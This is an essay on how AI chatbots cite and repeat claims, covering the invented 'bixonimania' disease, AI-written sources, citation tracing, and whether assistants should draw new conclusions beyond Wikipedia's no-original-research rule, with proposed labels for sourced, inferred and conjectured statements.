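Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition to find out whether chatbots would repeat it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the experiment. In early 2024, she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", which supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids from using screens.

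The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these answers were to questions that used the invented name, and a search for that name could have found little except the team's own pages. The answers to people who asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light are more worrying, because better information on that subject existed.

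Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how text on the web gets into a model's training data. But the chatbots were repeating the claim within months, faster than companies usually retrain their models, so at least some of them probably found it by searching the web.

*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper. Until the retraction, a chatbot could have cited a journal article instead of a preprint as evidence for the disease, and the article would have passed a filter that preferred peer-reviewed sources. The three researchers evidently hadn't read the papers they cited, so this step in the loop came from the same human fault that Rekdal describes.

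Testing whether chatbots have improved since the experiment would require a new hoax. The preprint server has removed the papers and bixonimania has its own Wikipedia page, so a system that searches the web today will easily find that the disease is fake.

### How many sources are AI-written

*Synthetic Sources?* measured how often chatbots cite AI-written pages by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of the unique pages they cited as AI-generated. The share was highest in answers about the environment.

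Whether 16% is high depends on how much of the web is AI-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. AI-written pages may therefore be less common among chatbots' citations than on the web as a whole. The comparison is rough, though, because the 24% covers all languages, includes pages that people wrote and AI only revised, and is adjusted for detector errors.

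AI text is also more common on less well-connected websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. About 12% of pages on the highest-ranked sites, such as the Internet Archive, contained AI text, compared with about 27% on the lowest-ranked, which include small-business and personal sites. Questions on obscure subjects are more likely to lead to these low-ranked sites, and Google's AI systems already rely less on well-known sites than its ordinary search does.

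Another study suggests that Google's AI Overviews favour AI-written pages (Kakimov and colleagues, summarised in *User First Intelligence*, 2026). On questions about topics such as health and money, the Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for each page's search ranking.

None of these figures measures copying. A leaflet that a nurse bases on her own records is still an independent source if she uses a chatbot to tidy it up, and a journalist may copy Wikipedia without using AI. The share of AI-written pages matters here mainly because an AI-written page often has no source except the other pages its model learned from.

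### Model collapse is a different problem

Circular citation is different from model collapse, though people sometimes confuse the two. In model collapse, models degrade because developers train them on the output of earlier models. Suppose 5% of the footbridges in a model's training data are wooden. If the model mentions wooden bridges slightly too rarely and developers train the next model on its output, the next model will mention them even more rarely. After several rounds wooden bridges may disappear, so the later models lose part of the variety of the original data.

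Circular citation affects one claim at a time and doesn't require training. A model trained only on human writing could still search the web, find three pages that copied one mistake, and present them as three confirmations. Both problems get worse as AI text fills the web, the source of most training text. But removing AI text from the training data would not stop a model from finding it in a search. Even if all AI text were removed from the web, the coati's nickname would still be in the newspapers.

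### Tracing claims to their origin

The most thorough remedy is to follow each chain of citations back until it reaches evidence or ends. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) tested this on the familiar claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the freshwater people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents that contained either claim or had been cited as support for it, and mapped which documents cited which.

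About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure and 60% of those for the water figure led to no supporting data. Half of these ended in a document that gave the figure without data or a reference, and the other half in a document that did not contain the figure. One paper gave 23 citations for the water figure, and none of the 39 paths that began there reached original data.

The percentages refer to paths, not papers. Puy and colleagues count each stretch of a chain separately, so a chain of three papers counts as three paths, and a few popular documents strongly affect the result. The researchers couldn't open the documents at the end of 11% of the paths.

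In about 9% of the paths, somebody had turned a hedged statement into a firm one, for example by stating a flat 40% and citing a source that gave 40–45%. An AI system that went back to the earlier document could restore the range.

A poorly supported figure can still be true. Puy and colleagues recalculated both figures from the available data. They estimated irrigation's share of wheat and maize at 18–50%, with most estimates below 40%, and its share of water withdrawals at 45–90%, so 70% remains quite plausible. Tracing the figures showed that thousands of repetitions had added very little evidence, but finding out what the evidence supported required new calculations.

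Tracing just two numbers this way would take about 308 hours, at five minutes for each of the 3,693 documents. AI agents could do much of this reading, which may be a better use of them than finding a tenth source for a claim that already has nine. The study shows that tracing can expose weak support, but it did not test whether readers or AI systems make fewer mistakes afterwards.

### Dates, provenance and independent origins

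Comparing dates takes less work. The Signpost recommends looking for a claim in sources older than the Wikipedia article that contains it. This is often easy because Wikipedia records when each edit was made public. Nobody had used the phrase "Brazilian aardvark" online before July 2008, which should have made every later use suspect. An early archive date can also help rule out AI authorship, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that hardly any pages archived before 2022 were AI-written.

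A source can't have copied a later one, but a later date doesn't prove that a source copied. A search would have found nothing about bixonimania from before 2024, or about COVID-19 from before 2020. A claim may also have older sources that are not online, such as the footbridge's opening programme in the county archive. The coati case shows that dates can reveal circular sourcing, but one case doesn't show how often they would wrongly suggest it.

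Writers can also record provenance, meaning where each source got its claim. Rekdal describes the honest citation for someone who has read only Larsson as "Hamblin, 1981, cited in Larsson", which lets readers know that the writer hasn't seen the original. The graph that Rasheed and colleagues propose for AI reports could hold such links, but they did not test it on real reports. As defined, the graph ends at the source the agent cited, so an agent that cited Larsson would have a complete path from claim to source. The graph would have to continue to Hamblin to reveal the missing evidence.

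With a record of that kind, a system could count independent origins instead of sources and tell the reader, for example, that five pages agree but all rely on one report. The probability example shows how much this could matter, but it is a calculation, not an experimental result.

A system that relied on reference lists alone would count far too many origins. In the irrigation study, about 30% of the documents in each network were the last in a citation chain, which made them look like separate origins. For the water figure, nearly 900 documents fit this description, but only about 1.5% of them, or roughly 13, contained supporting data. A system has to open the last document in each chain and look for evidence in it.

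Shared mistakes can reveal unrecorded copying. Rekdal notes that when several authors misreport a source in exactly the same way, they have almost certainly copied one another. Visokay and colleagues applied similar reasoning to two versions of the Pangram detector. The commercial version's errors were too similar to the open version's for it to count as independent evidence, so they left it out of their estimates and used it only to check error rates.

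Even an editor who traces a claim to its origin may not be able to report the finding in a Wikipedia article. An editor who worked out in 2012 that the coati's nickname came from an unsourced edit could have persuaded other editors to remove the nickname, but couldn't have added that it was a hoax, because no reliable source published that conclusion until 2014.

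## What the rule does to new conclusions

Wikipedia's ban on original research would have kept anyone from reporting the coati hoax there. The ban covers every new conclusion, however good the reasoning behind it. An encyclopedia can usually wait for somebody else to publish a conclusion first, but people often ask an AI system for conclusions that nobody will ever publish.

### "A and B, therefore C"

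Wikipedia's no original research policy, as worded in April 2024, bans synthesis as well as unpublished facts. If A appears in one source and B in another, an editor may not combine them to conclude C unless the same argument about the article's subject appears in a reliable source. The same applies to combining statements from different parts of a single source.

The ban extends to conclusions that an editor only hints at. The policy's example is a sentence saying that the United Nations exists to keep the peace, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world". Together, the two halves imply that the UN has failed. Changing "160 wars" to "only 160 wars" would make the sentence imply that the UN has done rather well. Both halves may have good sources, so a reader who checked each one would find nothing wrong with either version.

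In another example, one writer accuses another of plagiarism for copying references from someone else's book. An editor points out that the definition of plagiarism in Harvard's manual on using sources doesn't cover this. The editor may well be right, but the policy forbids the argument because no source has applied the manual to that dispute.

Routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out someone's age, are exempt if editors agree that the result is correct and meaningful. But editors should not compare statistics that different sources produced by different methods. They may also translate a source or read a figure off a chart. They may use primary sources, such as diaries and trial records, only for plain descriptions that any educated person could confirm without specialist knowledge. Any interpretation needs a secondary source, such as a historian's book.

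The rule applies to articles, but editors can reason freely about the sources on the talk pages where they discuss an article.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis that he had reached by reading. Raynaud's syndrome causes attacks, usually in the cold, in which blood vessels in the fingers or toes narrow and the skin turns white and numb. Papers on the condition reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped easily, and blood vessels that tightened too readily. Other papers reported that fish oil counteracted all three. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson put their findings together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

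If Wikipedia had existed then, an editor could have described the effects of fish oil in one article and the blood of Raynaud's patients in another, with a source for each. But Swanson's conclusion would have counted as synthesis. The exception for routine calculation wouldn't have covered it, because the conclusion doesn't follow logically from the premises. Thick blood might be a by-product of the condition, in which case thinning it would do nothing for the attacks, so somebody had to test fish oil on patients to find out.

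*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) is a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed them to cold water and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Among patients with no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The researchers concluded that fish oil did not help patients who had an underlying disease.

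The trial gives some support to Swanson's idea for one form of the condition. It was small and measured attacks in a laboratory, which may not match what patients experience in winter.

Once Swanson's article was in print, an editor could have reported the idea and attributed it to him. The rule therefore delays a conclusion until its author gets it published, which is a minor problem for a professor. A chatbot that noticed the same connection while talking to a patient would have no journal to submit it to. Under the rule it could not mention the connection, and the idea would probably be lost when the conversation ended.

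### The historian and the Haymarket trial

The rule can also keep out a correction drawn from original documents. In May 1886 somebody threw a bomb at police during a workers' rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago. A court convicted eight anarchists of conspiracy, and the state hanged four of them. Many historians regard the trial as a notorious injustice.

Timothy Messer-Kruse, a labour historian at Bowling Green State University, taught the Haymarket trial from a textbook that said it had lasted six weeks and that the prosecution had presented no evidence linking the defendants to the bombing. In NPR's *Wikipedia Policies Limit Editing Haymarket Bombing* (2012), he recalls a student asking what they had talked about for six weeks if there was no evidence. He couldn't answer, so he read the transcript.

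Wikipedia's article made the same claim as the textbook, and in 2009 he deleted the sentence. In NPR's *Truth And The World Of Wikipedia Gatekeepers* (2012), he explained that the court had heard 118 witnesses, many of them from the anarchist movement, along with chemical evidence and some embarrassed admissions by defendants. He conceded that people today might not think this enough to hang anyone. An editor restored the sentence within minutes and told him that the transcript and the coroner's records were not acceptable as sources.

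Messer-Kruse described the rest in an essay for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, excerpted in The Dish's *Wikipedia Is Not Truth* (2012). He had also cited one of his own peer-reviewed articles. An editor told him not to replace the view most sources supported with a minority one. Another told him that if most reliable sources "happen to repeat a flawed account", "Wikipedia will echo that". He tried again in 2011, when his book on the trial was newly published, and that edit lasted five minutes, according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012).

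Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, defended the editors on NPR, though he sympathised with Messer-Kruse. He argued that most editors are not historians and that nobody should want them to pretend they can weigh thousands of pages of testimony. He said they should rely on scholars to do it, then wait to see whether other scholars are persuaded. The journalist Rebecca Rosen blamed universities, where opinion is slow to change. Messer-Kruse answered that he had been publishing on the subject since 2003, and that old-fashioned encyclopedias, which commission experts, had already printed some of his findings.

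*Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder* (Skomorokh, 2012) covered the dispute in Wikipedia's own newspaper, and editors argued about it in the comments below. One counted only about a dozen edits by Messer-Kruse in each of the two years and thought he had given up too easily. Others pointed out that he had tried to cite a blog. Another had trouble matching his story to the article's recorded history. But one editor thought he had done nothing wrong and had run into people who behaved as if they owned the page.

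The article did change. Bowling Green State University reported later that February that the sentence about the lack of evidence was gone and that volunteers had taken up his other suggestions. By October the article gave his view that the trial was fair "by the standards of the age", below the views of other historians. But serious discussion began only after the essay came out, according to Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?*, and few people who find an error can get a national magazine to print their complaint.

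That placing was reasonable, because Messer-Kruse's own book describes a scholarly consensus that the men were innocent and the trial a sham, as editors noted in Wikipedia's *Talk:Haymarket affair/Archive 3* (2012). Other labour historians were not persuaded by the book. LAWCHA's *Haymarket on Trial* (2012), which introduces a round table on it for an association of labour historians, says that fair readers would see it as an attempt to convict the defendants, although Messer-Kruse denied that he was retrying them.

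But the editors treated a modest correction and a bold reinterpretation as the same thing. The quality of the evidence is a question for historians, but anyone can see from the transcript that the court heard 118 witnesses, and the 2024 policy would let an editor cite the transcript for that. The old sentence was harder to fix, because deciding whether testimony "connects" a man to a bomb takes some interpretation. An editor could still have cut the sentence without replacing it.

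Counting sources may also have given the consensus more weight than it deserved. Messer-Kruse's essay mentions a bibliography of 1,530 titles on the affair. A later contributor to the talk page, drawing on his book, said that leading historians had used the defence's own abstract of the trial instead of the full transcript. If so, many of those titles share one partisan source.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

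In autumn 2026 Wikipedia's editors had to deal with AI-written proofs that arrived faster than anyone could understand them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code that no human had read through.

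Lean's checker accepted the proof, but an editor could not have cited the code alone for the claim that the hypothesis is true. Understanding what a successful check establishes takes specialist knowledge, and 17 million lines are not a routine calculation. The policy would have let an editor write only that Alpöge had announced a proof.

Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that only a day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" in the proof. By the end of November, Wikipedia had one article about the proof and another about OpenAI's October release of mathematical papers. Its editors were calling the hypothesis a theorem and noting that mathematicians did not yet fully understand why it was true.

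The rule caused a delay of about a day for a famous result. The delay will be longer for the hundreds of obscure results in OpenAI's release. The policy rules out an article on any topic without reliable independent sources, and specialists may take years to write about a minor theorem, even one that Lean has already checked.

The rule was also a poor guide to which facts about the proof were reliable. Alpöge announced that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. He later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. For a few days, an editor could have cited Alpöge himself for a page count more than four times the real one.

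De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling the result a proof because they think a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Even if they are right, that is no reason to doubt the theorem.

### What a strict rule would stop an AI system from stating

Messer-Kruse's student combined two statements from one textbook, that the trial took six weeks and that the prosecution offered no evidence, to suggest that something was wrong. Her question was a very good one, but Wikipedia's policy forbids combining statements this way in an article. An AI system under a strict source rule could have repeated both statements to her, but it could not have pointed out that they seem to conflict.

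People often want an assistant to draw simple conclusions from more than one source. Suppose a museum's website gives its closing time as 5.30 and a bus company's timetable shows the last bus leaving at 5.10. A visitor planning the trip needs to know that staying until closing time means missing the last bus. No source has published that conclusion, and none is likely to.

A strict rule would also prevent criticism of published work. The fish-oil trial reports a *p*-value of 0.05 for the difference between five patients out of 11 and one out of nine. A *p*-value is the chance of getting a difference at least that extreme if the treatment does nothing. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives about 0.16 for those numbers. The researchers may have used a test that counts only differences in fish oil's favour, since one common test of that kind gives 0.05. Either way, the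 evidence is weaker than it looks, and anyone with statistical software can check the calculation. Under the strict rule, though, the system couldn't mention this to a patient until a journal had published it.

The rule would also bar a system from making its own forecasts. It could report an engineer's published estimate of how long a footbridge will last, but it could not make a new estimate from the inspection records.

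The largest loss to science would be new hypotheses from AI systems, some of which experiments have already supported. In early 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés, of Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It suggested that they borrow tails from different viruses, which his team had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The team's earlier papers contained much of the groundwork, so the system did something close to what Swanson did. Later that year, researchers at Google and Yale reported a model's prediction that the drug silmitasertib, given with a little interferon, would make some tumour cells more visible to the immune system. Laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction. Companies publicise their successes, so neither case shows how often such suggestions fail.

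Researchers have rarely measured the drawbacks of a strict rule in ordinary use. The closest measurement comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who told models to rely only on passages that applied to the question. As a result, the models withheld many answers they had previously got right. All the questions had known answers, so the experiment did not test inference or conjecture.

A made-up example shows where the losses would fall. Suppose a system receives 100 questions. A source states the answer to 60 of them, and the system gets 95% of these right. Another 20 require it to combine sources, and it gets 80% of those right. It has to make an educated guess on the last 20, and it gets half of those right.

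| What the system may state | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what a source states | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| Inferences from sources as well | 73 | 7 | 20 |
| Guesses as well | 83 | 17 | 0 |

Allowing inferences adds four right answers for every wrong one, while allowing guesses adds as many wrong answers as right ones. Someone planning a museum visit would want the inferences, and someone looking for research ideas might welcome the guesses too, as long as the system marked them as guesses.

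### Why an assistant is not an encyclopedia

An encyclopedia can leave discovery to people who publish elsewhere. Swanson published in a journal and Messer-Kruse with a university press, and Wikipedia could report on both afterwards. Its articles are also written for general readers, so they rarely need to solve one person's problem. A patient who takes three medicines and has an unusual diet might ask an AI system about a combination that perhaps no paper has described. "No source covers this" may be an honest answer, but a pharmacist would be expected to reason from what the sources do cover.

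A chat is in some ways more like a Wikipedia talk page than an article. People use talk pages to work things out, and Wikipedia doesn't apply its ban on original research there. This suggests holding an AI system to the ban when it drafts an encyclopedia article and relaxing the ban when the system is helping someone think.

But Wikipedia had good reasons for the ban, and some of them apply even more strongly to AI. The policy stops people from using an encyclopedia to promote their own theories, and a machine can produce theories in huge numbers. Suppose a system applies Swanson's method to every pairing of 1,000 substances with 1,000 diseases, and the substance helps in 1,000 of the million pairs. If the system picks out 80% of those and only 1% of the rest, it will propose 800 treatments that work and 9,990 that don't, so about 7% of its suggestions will be right. Finding out which ones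 are right would require a lot of testing, since testing fish oil on just one condition took 32 patients and 17 weeks.

Lih's objection to amateurs interpreting trial records also applies to chatbots, because somebody who asks a chatbot to interpret them is usually an amateur who can't tell whether it has done it well. The case for letting assistants draw new conclusions therefore depends on users being able to distinguish those conclusions from established ones.

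### Labelling statements as sourced, inferred or conjectured

One compromise is to let the system make sourced, inferred and conjectural claims, and label each one. A sourced claim would have a passage that supports it. An inferred claim would follow from other claims, which the system would list along with its reasoning. A conjecture would go beyond what its premises establish, and the system would say what might confirm or refute it.

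A draft policy on Tolkien Gateway, a wiki about J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction, offers a small precedent. It would let editors include dates, sizes and ancient word forms they had deduced themselves, provided they tagged the passage as original research and worded it as an approximation or a possibility. The stakes are low there because, unlike with medical claims, nobody's health depends on the answer.

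Here is how the labels might apply to Swanson's argument.

| Statement | Label | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fish oil makes blood thinner | Sourced | Read the cited study |
| Some people with Raynaud's have unusually thick blood | Sourced | Read the cited study |
| Fish oil acts on something that is abnormal in some people with Raynaud's | Inferred | See whether it follows from the two statements above |
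| Fish oil may reduce attacks of Raynaud's | Conjectured | Run a trial |

The line between a sourced claim and a new conclusion is blurry. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test counts George Harrison's age as attributable to a passage that gives only his dates, so by their definition that small inference is sourced. A company would have to settle such cases in advance. Otherwise, two people checking the same report would disagree about the labels even if they agreed about everything else. Wikipedia's exception for routine calculations is a sensible place to draw the line, because readers seldom need to be warned that a figure comes from simple arithmetic.

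Each label needs its own check. Auditors already know how to compare a sourced statement with its source. For an inferred statement, they could give the listed premises to someone who hasn't seen the conclusion and ask what follows. They could also withhold a premise and ask the system again, as researchers have done to test whether models use the documents they cite. If the conclusion never changes, the system probably didn't rely on that premise. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

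Auditors can't check a single conjecture until somebody tests it, but over time they can check a system's stated probabilities against its record. If a system gives its conjectures a 20% chance of being true, about a fifth of those that people test should turn out to be true. The record would be skewed if people tested only the most promising ones.

Readers also need to know how far to trust an inference, because good citations for the premises can make an argument look much safer than it is. If an argument relies on five premises, each 95% likely to be true, and the reasoning is 90% likely to be valid, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.95⁵ × 0.9, or about 70%, assuming the errors are independent. If the argument fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the reader loses this reason to believe it.

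The easiest way to abuse the labels is to label an inference as sourced and cite its premises. The citations would be real and relevant, and a hurried reader would find much of the statement in them. Citation audits already find many claims with this kind of partial support. A system could also label everything a conjecture, so that nobody could blame it for a mistake. Auditors could discourage this by counting the conjectures for which a quick search finds a source.

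Labels on individual statements would not show how the sentence about the United Nations misleads. A system could truthfully mark both halves as sourced and leave the reader to draw the conclusion, which would have no label because no sentence states it. To catch this, someone would have to read the whole passage and ask what it suggests.

Even an honest label can get lost if a user pastes a conjecture into a blog post without it. Another system can then cite the post and call the claim sourced. Something similar happened with the irrigation figures, where people restated estimates as facts when they copied them. Putting the doubt into the sentence itself, as in "fish oil may help, but nobody has tested it", would survive copying better than a coloured tag beside it.

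Companies may not want to label their AI systems' guesses, because people in Li and Aral's experiment trusted answers less when highlighting showed where the system was unsure.
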